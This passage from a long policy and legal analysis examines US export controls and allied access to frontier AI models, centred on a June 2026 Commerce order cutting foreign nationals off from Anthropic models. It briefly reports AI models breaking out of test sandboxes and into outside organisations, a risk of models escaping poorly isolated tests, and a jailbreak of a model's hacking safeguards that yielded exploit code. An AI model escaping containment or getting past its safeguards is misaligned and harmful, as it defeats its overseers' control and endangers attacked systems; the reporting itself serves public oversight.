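The best evidence that access to Anthropic's models resumed came in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that UK AISI, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Neither Anthropic nor the British government appears to have said whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. The answer matters less now that a newer version has replaced Mythos 5.1, but it would show whether the reversal covered models that Anthropic had already withheld.

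No published text seems to record the new arrangement either. The public knows about it only from a newspaper report, a minister's speech and the tests that followed. On the day of Narayan's speech, UK AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which names the American centre as a partner and says UK AISI does not seek to impose requirements on developers. That statement may reassure American companies, but it does not give Britain a right to access their models.

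### Who should test first?

The main American argument for seeing a model before anyone else is that American agencies can use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems and fix them before more people know what the model can do.

Each additional tester also adds risk, because staff could leak an unannounced ability or a model could escape from a badly isolated test. The July incident gives this argument some support, though Anthropic had to admit that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests. American officials may also consider that UK AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A new way to break into computers could be useful to any intelligence service, including an ally's.

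Britain can answer that it is better equipped to do the testing. *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story in Independent en Español, reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what UK AISI gets. The centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Britain could face a long delay if an office this small has to finish testing first.

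The wait would also leave British networks exposed. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's cyber security centre advised organisations to deal with weaknesses in internet-facing systems within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. British officials can't prepare specific advice about a model they haven't seen. A weakness that Britain fails to fix in a shared network can also harm Americans.

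How much Britain loses when American agencies test a model first depends largely on whether the developer waits for both governments before releasing it. If the American review takes a week and British testers then get three weeks before the launch, the United States gets its head start and Britain loses little. But if the developer launches as soon as the American review ends, British testers get the model only when everyone else does, including criminals.

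By this standard, the treatment of Mythos 5.1 is hard to defend. From launch day, anyone could try to break the safeguards on Fable 5.1, but an allied government could not examine the same model without them. A short American head start before the launch would have served the stated purpose. Keeping the model from British testers after the launch did little to protect American systems, unless officials thought UK AISI was likely to leak or misuse what it found.

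The two governments could also treat access to a model separately from access to the findings. Both institutes could start testing on the same day and agree to report any software weakness to the company that can repair it before telling their own intelligence agencies. This would address the American concern about repairs without making Britain wait, though each government would have to trust the other to keep the agreement.

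### Terms that would make access dependable

The events of 2026 suggest what a written agreement between the two governments and each developer should include:

- The agreement should say which models it covers. A simple rule would be that UK AISI gets every model that the developer gives to CAISI, including versions with weaker safeguards. That would have covered Mythos 5.1 if CAISI had tested it.
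- One named American office should speak for the whole government, so that a promise from the Commerce Department still holds when the White House changes its mind.
- If American agencies go first, they should have a fixed number of days. British access should then begin automatically, without anyone having to grant permission.
- Testers need a minimum period before release and enough computing power to repeat long tests. The developer should delay the launch if it delivers the model late.
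- The developer should provide the version it intends to release, and allow new tests if it trains the model further.
- Testers should get the model with safeguards on and off, along with documents explaining how the safeguards work. OpenAI already gives some private assessors more than this. Apollo Research, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri count among Britain's AI testing firms, will also see records of worrying behaviour, according to ITPro.
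- UK AISI should have to isolate its tests from the internet unless the developer agrees otherwise, and to report an escape within hours to the developer, both governments and anyone the model has attacked.
- The text should name the British agencies that may see the results and require the developer's consent before any other country does.
- The developer should have a short, fixed time to ask for the removal of trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. UK AISI should make the final decision on everything else in its public report.
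- Either government should be able to suspend access in an emergency, but it should have to give written reasons and review the decision within a few weeks. Tests that have already begun should continue unless they are the cause of the emergency.

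## The legal tools that reach foreign persons, and what each one covers

An American company that wants to show sensitive technology to an ally's citizens has to follow US law on foreign persons, even if the two governments have an agreement. Which law applies depends on what the company wants to share. Nuclear weapons information is Restricted Data, no matter who holds it. The State Department controls military technology through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Most other technology, including AI, falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) four tools.

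| Tool | What it covers | Whom it stops | Who must act | How fast the government can impose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Information about nuclear weapons and the materials for them | Everyone without a clearance and a need to know, including Americans | Anyone who holds the information | At once, because the information is secret from the start |
| ITAR | Listed weapons and military equipment, with the technical data and services that go with them | All foreign persons, with some exemptions for allies | The company, which needs State Department approval | At once for listed items, but usually months to change the list |
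| Deemed-export rule | Technology and source code that the EAR already control | Foreign persons in the United States whose country needs a licence | Whoever shows them the technology | At once, when BIS controls the item |
| Published item control | Any item that BIS describes on its list | People and places that the entry names | Every company that has the item | Usually months to write, then days |
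| Temporary classification (0Y521) | New technology that has no entry on the list | Foreign persons from nearly every country | Every company that has the item | Sooner than a permanent entry, but three departments must agree |
| Is-informed letter | Items that the letter names | People and places that the letter names | Only the company that receives it | Hours |

### How the tools work

Restricted Data is the only one of these tools that stops Americans as well as foreigners, and it applies even to information that no government scientist produced. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article for about six months, until the government dropped the case because similar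 information had appeared elsewhere. By the government's reasoning, an AI model's answer could be Restricted Data even if the model derived it from public sources.

ITAR covers assistance as well as objects and documents. Under the text reprinted by CustomsMobile, performing a "defense service" for a foreign person is an export, even inside the United States. An American engineer who helps a foreign air force adapt a model to guide its missiles may need approval, even if she hands over no drawings. A general-purpose chatbot isn't on the State Department's list, but the department can put an unlisted military item in a miscellaneous category while it works on a permanent entry.

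A published item control is an entry on BIS's list, with its own Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Writing an entry is usually slow because several departments have to agree. Before the January 2025 rule on chips and model weights, BIS consulted other departments for about a year, according to its explanation in the Federal Register, and then gave companies four months to comply. A finished rule can take effect much faster. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS released the November 2026 chip rule three days before it took effect and asked for public comments afterwards.

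The 0Y521 series is a temporary category for technology too new to have its own entry. The Y is replaced by a letter for the type of item, such as D for software or E for technology. Under eCFR's *Regional stability*, the Commerce Department can use the category if the Defense and State departments agree, either because an item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or for foreign policy reasons. Exporting the item then requires a licence for every country except Australia, Britain and Canada.

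This control lapses after a year unless BIS moves the item to a permanent entry or extends the deadline. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the United States has asked an international export-control body to adopt the same control. After that, the head of BIS has to decide that national security or foreign policy justifies a further extension. In January 2020 BIS used the series for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do the same for AI models once it has identified the technical features that concern it. Developers would then know in advance which models need a licence.

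An is-informed letter is faster because officials don't have to define a whole class of technology. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. But other developers can't read such a letter to learn whether their own models might be next, and officials can change or withdraw it as quickly as they sent it.

### The deemed-export rule, step by step

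Suppose an American chip company wants to show a newly hired engineer in Texas its notes on making gate-all-around transistors, a design for the newest chips. The company has to work through five steps.

1. **Is the item controlled?** The company looks for it on BIS's list. Information that anyone can freely read, such as a published paper, falls outside the EAR. Unpublished technology for making these transistors has its own entry, ECCN 3E905, so the company has to continue. If the notes had no entry, it could show them to people from most countries without a licence.
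2. **Would the company release technology or source code?** Letting the engineer read the notes counts as a release. For computer programs, BIS applies the rule to source code, which people write and read, but not to object code, the version that a computer runs. The engineer could therefore use a controlled program at work, but the company might need a licence to let her read its source code.
3. **Is the engineer a foreign person?** The company can stop here if she isn't, for example because she has a green card or asylum.
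4. **Which country counts?** BIS generally goes by whichever foreign citizenship or permanent residence she obtained last. An engineer who was born in China and later became Canadian counts as Canadian. A Canadian who later became a permanent resident of China would count as Chinese. Her American work visa makes no difference, because it doesn't give her permanent residence.
5. **Does that country need a licence?** For ECCN 3E905, eCFR exempts most foreign staff but not those whose country is in group D:1 or D:5, which include China and Russia. The company can show the notes to a Canadian at once. It has to get a licence before it shows them to a newly hired Chinese citizen.

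The last step depends heavily on how BIS writes each control, so officials can stop technology from leaving the country without removing the foreigners who already work on it. The licence requirements for advanced AI chips and their technology don't apply to deemed exports. A company that needs a licence to send a chip design to Shanghai can therefore show it to a Chinese citizen in California without one, unless another control covers the design. BIS also exempted most existing employees as of 6 September 2024 from several newer controls, including those on quantum computing technology.

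A similar rule, with exceptions, applies outside the United States. If an American company's London office shows controlled source code to an Indian colleague, the company has made a "deemed reexport" to India, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

### How ITAR treats people with two nationalities

Under ITAR, showing military technical data to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. Boston College's guide for researchers compares this rule with the EAR's.

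A British engineer who used to be a Chinese citizen is treated as British under the EAR, but as both British and Chinese under ITAR. Because the United States has an arms embargo on China, the State Department would probably refuse permission to share ITAR-controlled technology with the engineer. The State Department office in charge of ITAR also considers a person's country of birth, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports*. A company therefore has to ask staff about their past citizenships and birthplace as well as their current citizenships, which can conflict with job-discrimination law.

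Both approaches use nationality as a rough substitute for loyalty. The EAR can miss someone who took a new passport but still has close ties to officials in the old country, while ITAR can exclude someone who left that country as a baby and has never been back. Neither rule depends on whether the person is in contact with a foreign government, which is what an investigator would most want to know.

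### The only published control on model weights

In January 2025 BIS created ECCN 4E091, which Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes as the first export control on model weights. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (additions, multiplications and other calculations), counted across all stages of training. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its fastest, so 10,000 chips would need nearly four months at full speed to reach that total. BIS considered computing power a reasonable stand-in for what a model can do, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* reports that the agency believed no existing model had reached the threshold but expected some to reach it soon.

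BIS exempted models whose weights were already public. It also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than the most powerful open one, so the threshold could rise over time. If a Chinese developer had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, an American company could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence. BIS also exempted closed models built from open ones, as long as the extra training stayed below a limit. These exemptions made sense because controlling an American model does little good if a rival can download a better one. But computing power is only a rough measure of a model's ability, because a developer with better methods can train a stronger model with less of it.

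Exporters needed a licence to send weights above the threshold to any country. BIS would normally approve exports to the 18 partners in the first tier and refuse them elsewhere, according to the National Law Review. The control also covered weights that foreign companies had trained on chips subject to American export law, under a provision reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. A Brazilian company that trained a large enough model in Brazil on such chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to Argentina.

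The control hardly affected foreign staff in the United States. BIS exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of any nationality at companies based in the United States or one of the partner countries. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American developer could have worked directly with the weights without a licence, but a visiting academic from China would have needed one. BIS was therefore stricter about transistor designs than about the weights of the most advanced AI models. It also put no new limits on foreign customers who used a model through an app or an online connection. In explaining the rule, BIS said it wanted to control where weights were stored while keeping the models available abroad.

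Companies never had to follow the control in practice, because the Trump administration abandoned the whole rule in May 2025, just before the compliance date. BIS had yet to withdraw the rule formally, but its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*. The text was still in the regulations in June 2026, according to eCFR.

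Reviving this control would not have had the same effect as the letter the Commerce Department sent Anthropic that month, because the control exempted Anthropic's permanent foreign staff and allowed remote use. BIS removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026, along with the provision on foreign-made weights, according to Holland & Knight. No published entry has since covered model weights specifically. BIS can still write to individual companies, and its general bans on exports to embargoed countries and for weapons programmes still apply.

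### Whether remote use is an export

Most foreigners who use a frontier model have only remote access to it. For years BIS treated providing such access as outside its rules, and it explained why in three advisory opinions on cloud computing.

In 2009 BIS considered companies that rent out computing power and reasoned, as quoted by WilmerHale, that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A customer who uses the rented computers to send a controlled design abroad is still responsible for that export. In 2011 BIS added that a provider doesn't need deemed-export licences for foreign technicians just because they maintain computers that hold customers' data. In 2014 it took the same approach to software that customers use online without downloading it.

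By this reasoning, a software engineer in Paris who uses an American model to check her code has not received an export of the model. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on the opinions and that all three were still on BIS's website in June 2026. But they are BIS's interpretation of its own rules, and BIS can change that interpretation. In the letter to Anthropic, BIS took the opposite view, treating access to a model as an export and relying on powers over emerging technologies and foreign military intelligence.

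The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would settle much of this by giving BIS explicit power to control remote access to items under the EAR. The bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law by mid-November 2026, according to WilmerHale. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Critics of the letter argue that Congress would not need to consider the bill if BIS already had this power. That isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and American courts give little weight to bills that Congress hasn't passed. BIS's own lobbying for the bill is more awkward for the government, because the agency apparently thought that it needed new authority, or at least that its existing authority was open to challenge.

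BIS restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips in November 2026 without waiting for Congress. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of that rule and calls it a significant exception to the earlier cloud guidance. BIS has a stronger argument for restricting the use of chips than of models, because a licence for hardware can include conditions on how the buyer uses it. A foreigner who uses a chatbot hasn't bought any hardware, and the developer may not have exported any.

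### When an answer is itself controlled technology

The government could also argue that some of a model's answers are exports, whether or not the model itself is one. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item. If a model gives a user in another country unpublished instructions for making a controlled missile part, those instructions could be controlled technology. The developer would then have exported the answer, even though the model never left the developer's computers. If the user were a foreign person in the United States, the same answer could be a deemed export.

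This argument is easiest to apply to detailed technical instructions. The EAR defines "required" narrowly, covering only information particularly responsible for an item's controlled features. A general lesson on how rockets burn fuel wouldn't count, but a method for making a nozzle accurate enough for a long-range missile might. An answer that only repeats a published textbook would also fall outside the rules.

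Software flaws are a harder case. BIS controls some technology for developing "intrusion software", which includes certain tools for breaking into computers, but exempts reporting flaws and responding to attacks. A model might write the same code for a hospital testing its own network and for a criminal who wants to attack it, so the developer would need to know who was asking and why.

It is also unclear who makes the export. The cloud opinions imply that a customer who uses online software to create a controlled design is responsible for what happens to it. A model's developer can argue that it doesn't know what each of its many customers will ask, but it has more control over the result than a company that only rents out computers, because it chose how to train the model and which requests to block.

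Mayer Brown thinks BIS may have been mainly concerned with what Anthropic's models could produce for an attacker, and may not have been claiming control over AI models in general. The law firm also points out that the letter didn't identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use. The argument about the models' answers is incomplete without such an item. Even if BIS identified one, the argument would support blocking particular answers more readily than cutting off a foreign customer who uses the models for ordinary work, such as a spreadsheet.

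### Five people under two controls

The table applies these rules to five people who work with an American developer's model. Four are in the United States and the fifth is an American in London. The narrow EAR control requires a licence only for China, while the broad one covers all foreign persons and anything the company sends abroad. Neither exempts staff. The test report contains unpublished information about making a weapon. "No" means the company doesn't need a licence.

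| Person | Copy weights: China only | Use remotely: China only | Read report: China only | Copy weights: all foreign | Use remotely: all foreign | Read report: all foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German with a green card | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Indian on a work visa | No | No | No | Licence | Disputed | Licence |
| China-born British citizen on a work visa | No | No | No, but ITAR may count China | Licence | Disputed | Licence |
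| Iranian with asylum | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| American in London | No | No | No | Licence, because the file goes abroad | Disputed | Licence, because the report goes abroad |

The narrow control does not stop any of the five from reading the report, provided the China-born Briton's British citizenship is more recent than any Chinese citizenship he has held. If the report described a weapon on the State Department's list, ITAR would apply instead, and the company would need approval for him and for the Indian. If he had ever been a Chinese citizen, the application for him would also count as an application for China. If the report covered the design of a nuclear weapon, it would be Restricted Data, and all five, including the American, would need a clearance to read it.

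Under the broad control, the Iranian can see more than the Briton, even though Britain is a close ally of the United States and Iran has almost no trade with it. The Iranian has been granted asylum, which makes him a protected person, so his nationality no longer matters under the EAR. Before that, he was a foreign person from Iran, and the company would have needed a licence to show him even fairly ordinary controlled technology.

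The American in London isn't a foreign person, but sending him a file still takes it out of the country. An exception may apply if he is on a business trip or a temporary posting. Whether he may use the model from London depends on whether remote access counts as an export, which is disputed. If BIS is right that it does, a control on all exports could reach him, though an order that mentioned only foreign persons would not.

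The answer for the German would be less certain under an order that barred "foreign nationals" without defining the phrase. A company with 90 minutes to comply might exclude him to be safe.

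## The June 2026 order that cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to cut foreign nationals off from its two newest models, and it cut off everyone, including Americans. The controls lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether they were legal.

### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, directing federal agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement for previewing new models. Developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would also get it early, according to S&P Global (2026). Security officials had 60 days to devise a classified test to determine which models the arrangement covered. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that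 the order disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing strong models with organisations that defend computer systems. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. The government's preview arrangement didn't exist yet, though Anthropic says it had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

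Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a 24-hour scramble between the discovery and the order.

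The two sides disagree about what happened in those hours, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic mentions no such request in its public statements of 12 and 30 June. In the first, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one potential bypass.

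Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic that Friday evening. "Until further notice", the company needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report on the text, carried by NewsTimes as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Within hours Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer, though its other models stayed available.

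### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic cut off their access too because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and only about 90 minutes to comply.

An internet connection or a payment card can suggest where a customer lives, but neither shows citizenship. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic would have had to distinguish a French tourist in Chicago from an American or a French citizen with a green card. It could have asked users to declare their status, but some would have lied, and Anthropic would have faced penalties if it failed to comply.

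Banks routinely check customers' identity documents, so an AI developer could probably build a similar system in a few months, but it could not do so in one Friday evening for a product that people also used through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

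### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's filters deliberately block many harmless requests along with dangerous ones, so that Fable 5 answers only requests that look clearly safe. The company calls this extra caution a safety margin. A bypass that unlocks only requests inside the margin does little harm, while a universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of dangerous tasks.

Anthropic considers Amazon's finding minor. Fable 5 identified several software flaws that its filters should have stopped it from discussing, and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. It reports that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

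Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to S&P Global.

Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers approved of safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate, though they may have reached that view only after 12 June. Anthropic's account is more specific than the government's because it includes the names of the models Anthropic compared. But the company ran the comparison tests itself, and outsiders can't repeat them without Amazon's report.

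On 14 June, more than 100 security specialists, including leaders from Adobe and Nvidia, published an open letter asking the government to withdraw the order, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of the signatories regularly used other models for security work. They also argued that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous when Chinese models were only months behind.

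Those arguments are hard to combine, because defenders lose little if other models work just as well. Anthropic itself claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people. The signatories had a stronger case when they asked for an open, scientific way to assess such risks, since nobody outside the dispute could judge how serious this one was.

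### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Lutnick partly lifted the controls in a second letter on 26 June. Mayer Brown says the letter came one week after the first, but the dates it gives are two weeks apart. The letter removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

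Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had the stronger safeguards. This makes some sense if officials mainly feared that the wrong people would get access, because they could check a list of known institutions but not millions of public accounts. Read literally, the letter also had the odd effect of letting a foreign engineer at Anthropic work with Mythos 5 while still requiring a licence to show him the better-guarded version of the same model.

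The exemption mattered to the institutions on the list mainly because of their foreign staff, since the first letter had not barred Americans. A power company could now let its whole security team use Mythos 5 without checking anyone's immigration status.

Foreign organisations had to wait to regain access. Semafor reports that American officials had worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That was a reason to examine particular partners, but the first group to regain access included no allied institutions.

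On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. He attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of diversion risk, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Although it no longer needed a licence, Mythos 5 was still available only to the approved American organisations, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to extend access to its other partners at home and abroad.

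Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter with the government's help. The company says the filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding. Users may therefore still be able to get this work done with Opus 4.8, in which case the filter would do little for security if the government's fears were justified.

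The letter of 30 June records three commitments by Anthropic, which Spencer Fane lists. The company will look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The detailed terms are not public. Anthropic's own announcement goes further:

- Selected government agencies will get early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them.
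- Anthropic will notify officials when it finds serious jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and show them its reports on attackers before it publishes them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easy it is to find. If the companies and the government had agreed on such a scale before June, they could have compared scores for Amazon's finding instead of arguing over whether any bypass justified a recall.

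Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 law behind BIS's regulations, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

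Section 4817 suits an urgent letter fairly well, since its examples of interim controls include informing a company that it needs a licence. The dispute is over what the department must do first. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), with 12 questions about the order. They asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believe the section requires. In July Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said that is-informed letters don't need such a review. That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but section 4817 may still require more before BIS controls an emerging technology.

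Another objection is that the letter treated a whole model as technology without naming any item that the model was needed to make or use. The department could cite the word "models" in the EAR's definition of technology, but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, long before models of this kind existed. A safer argument is that the weights are technology, since Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export control. That argument would support restrictions on foreign employees who handle the weights, but not on customers, who never receive them.

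To restrict customers, the department has to show that using a model remotely counts as exporting or releasing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* tests this against BIS's 2016 explanation of its rules. BIS said that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical access isn't one either, because neither necessarily reveals the technology. A person who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its weights or source code.

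The government could reply that a rival can copy the model from its answers alone by distillation, as Anthropic itself has complained. The essay compares this risk to reverse engineering, in which a programmer laboriously works out a program's source code from its object code. That possibility doesn't make showing someone object code a deemed export. The government's reply is also weak because a developer who distils a model creates new weights that imitate the original's behaviour, and never receives the original weights.

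The essay also suggests that Anthropic could use an exception for widely disseminated software. This is hard to reconcile with the main objection, because software that stays on the developer's computers has hardly been disseminated.

Section 744.22(b) concerns military intelligence in named countries, but Lutnick also applied it to Canadians and Britons, and didn't say which intelligence activity he feared. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says is-informed letters have usually required licences for dealings with specific companies, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

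The government's best reply is that a Chinese intelligence officer would not open an account from Beijing in his own name, and might go through a company in a friendly country. A rule against diversion has to cover some people outside the target country, because they are the ones who pass the technology on. If officials believed on 12 June that anyone with an account could use a dangerous ability, they could defend a short worldwide stop while they worked out which users were risky. They could add that some answers, such as working attack code, might themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein raised that possibility and, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the government's legal framework was at least plausible.

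This better explains why an order might reach beyond China than why it would treat foreigners differently from Americans, since a spy can also use an American front company. It also doesn't show that remote use is an export, which both provisions require before they can restrict a customer. The department therefore had a fairly good case for controlling copies of the weights but a weak one for controlling ordinary use.

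### Legion's lawsuit

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawsuits, challenged the order in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). However, the model had been available for only three days before the shutdown.

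Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under ECRA and other laws. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which American sanctions law protects from some government restrictions. Legion's employees in Canada probably strengthened its position, because the order plainly covered them, while the government could have blamed Anthropic for cutting off American customers.

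Legion dropped the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyers announced this in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, and there is no sign that the judge ruled on any of its arguments. The same thing could easily happen again, because a developer that needs the department's goodwill has little reason to sue, and its customers have much less reason to once they can use the model again.

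### Retaliation, process and strategy

Some observers suspected a political motive for the June order. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on using its models in autonomous weapons and surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. In August a federal judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

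But another department issued the June order, after a warning from one of Anthropic's investors. Two weeks later, the government also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model. A political motive is still possible, since only Anthropic is known to have received a compulsory order, but the evidence for it is much weaker than in the Pentagon case.

Rasser says his criticism doesn't depend on the motive. He objects that one company's unverified claim about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown, because the government had no trusted process for checking the claim. He wants Congress to create an agency that would test such claims and choose a remedy proportionate to the danger. Allied governments could eventually recognise one another's reviews.

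RUSI is more concerned about who decides on access, arguing that governments are moving the decision out of open politics and into a small circle of security officials. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but a published law sets out its powers, while the American preview depends on a classified threshold. RUSI adds that a developer negotiating alone is easier to pressure than one that can point to an industry-wide standard.

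In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser reject the aim as well as the method. They argue that the United States can't stay ahead by denying its models to others, and should regulate them at home while keeping them open to the world. They describe the Chinese developer Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the day after the order as a response to it, but Z.ai can't have built the model overnight, so the order could have affected only the timing and the advertising. Their argument about trust is better supported, because foreign customers had just seen a product disappear without notice.

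They also claim that a ban on foreign nationals excludes most engineers at American AI companies, and cite foreign-born shares of up to 70 per cent. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts and set out in law. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, similarly complained that major policy was reaching companies through private letters. Kessler said he expected more rules on releasing frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

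### What followed for other models

On 26 June, the day of the second letter, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI as saying it had "shared" their participation with the government. Semafor described the partners as government-approved. Sharing the names would leave the choice of partners with OpenAI, while an approval requirement would let officials reject them. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step towards wider release in the following weeks.

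In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, carried by ChinaTechNews.com). One source said that Gold Eagle, a new government programme that works with private companies to find and fix software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approving access. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said companies alone decided their timing and scope.

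The denial matches the text of the executive order, which makes cooperation voluntary. But Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's procedure. OpenAI received its request while a competitor's best public model was still switched off. A developer in that position is legally free to refuse but has good reason to expect trouble if it does.

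Sacks had defended the June order as a last resort, but by mid-July he was worried about how American restrictions would affect the race with China. After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, he warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down".

### A narrower order for the same 18 days

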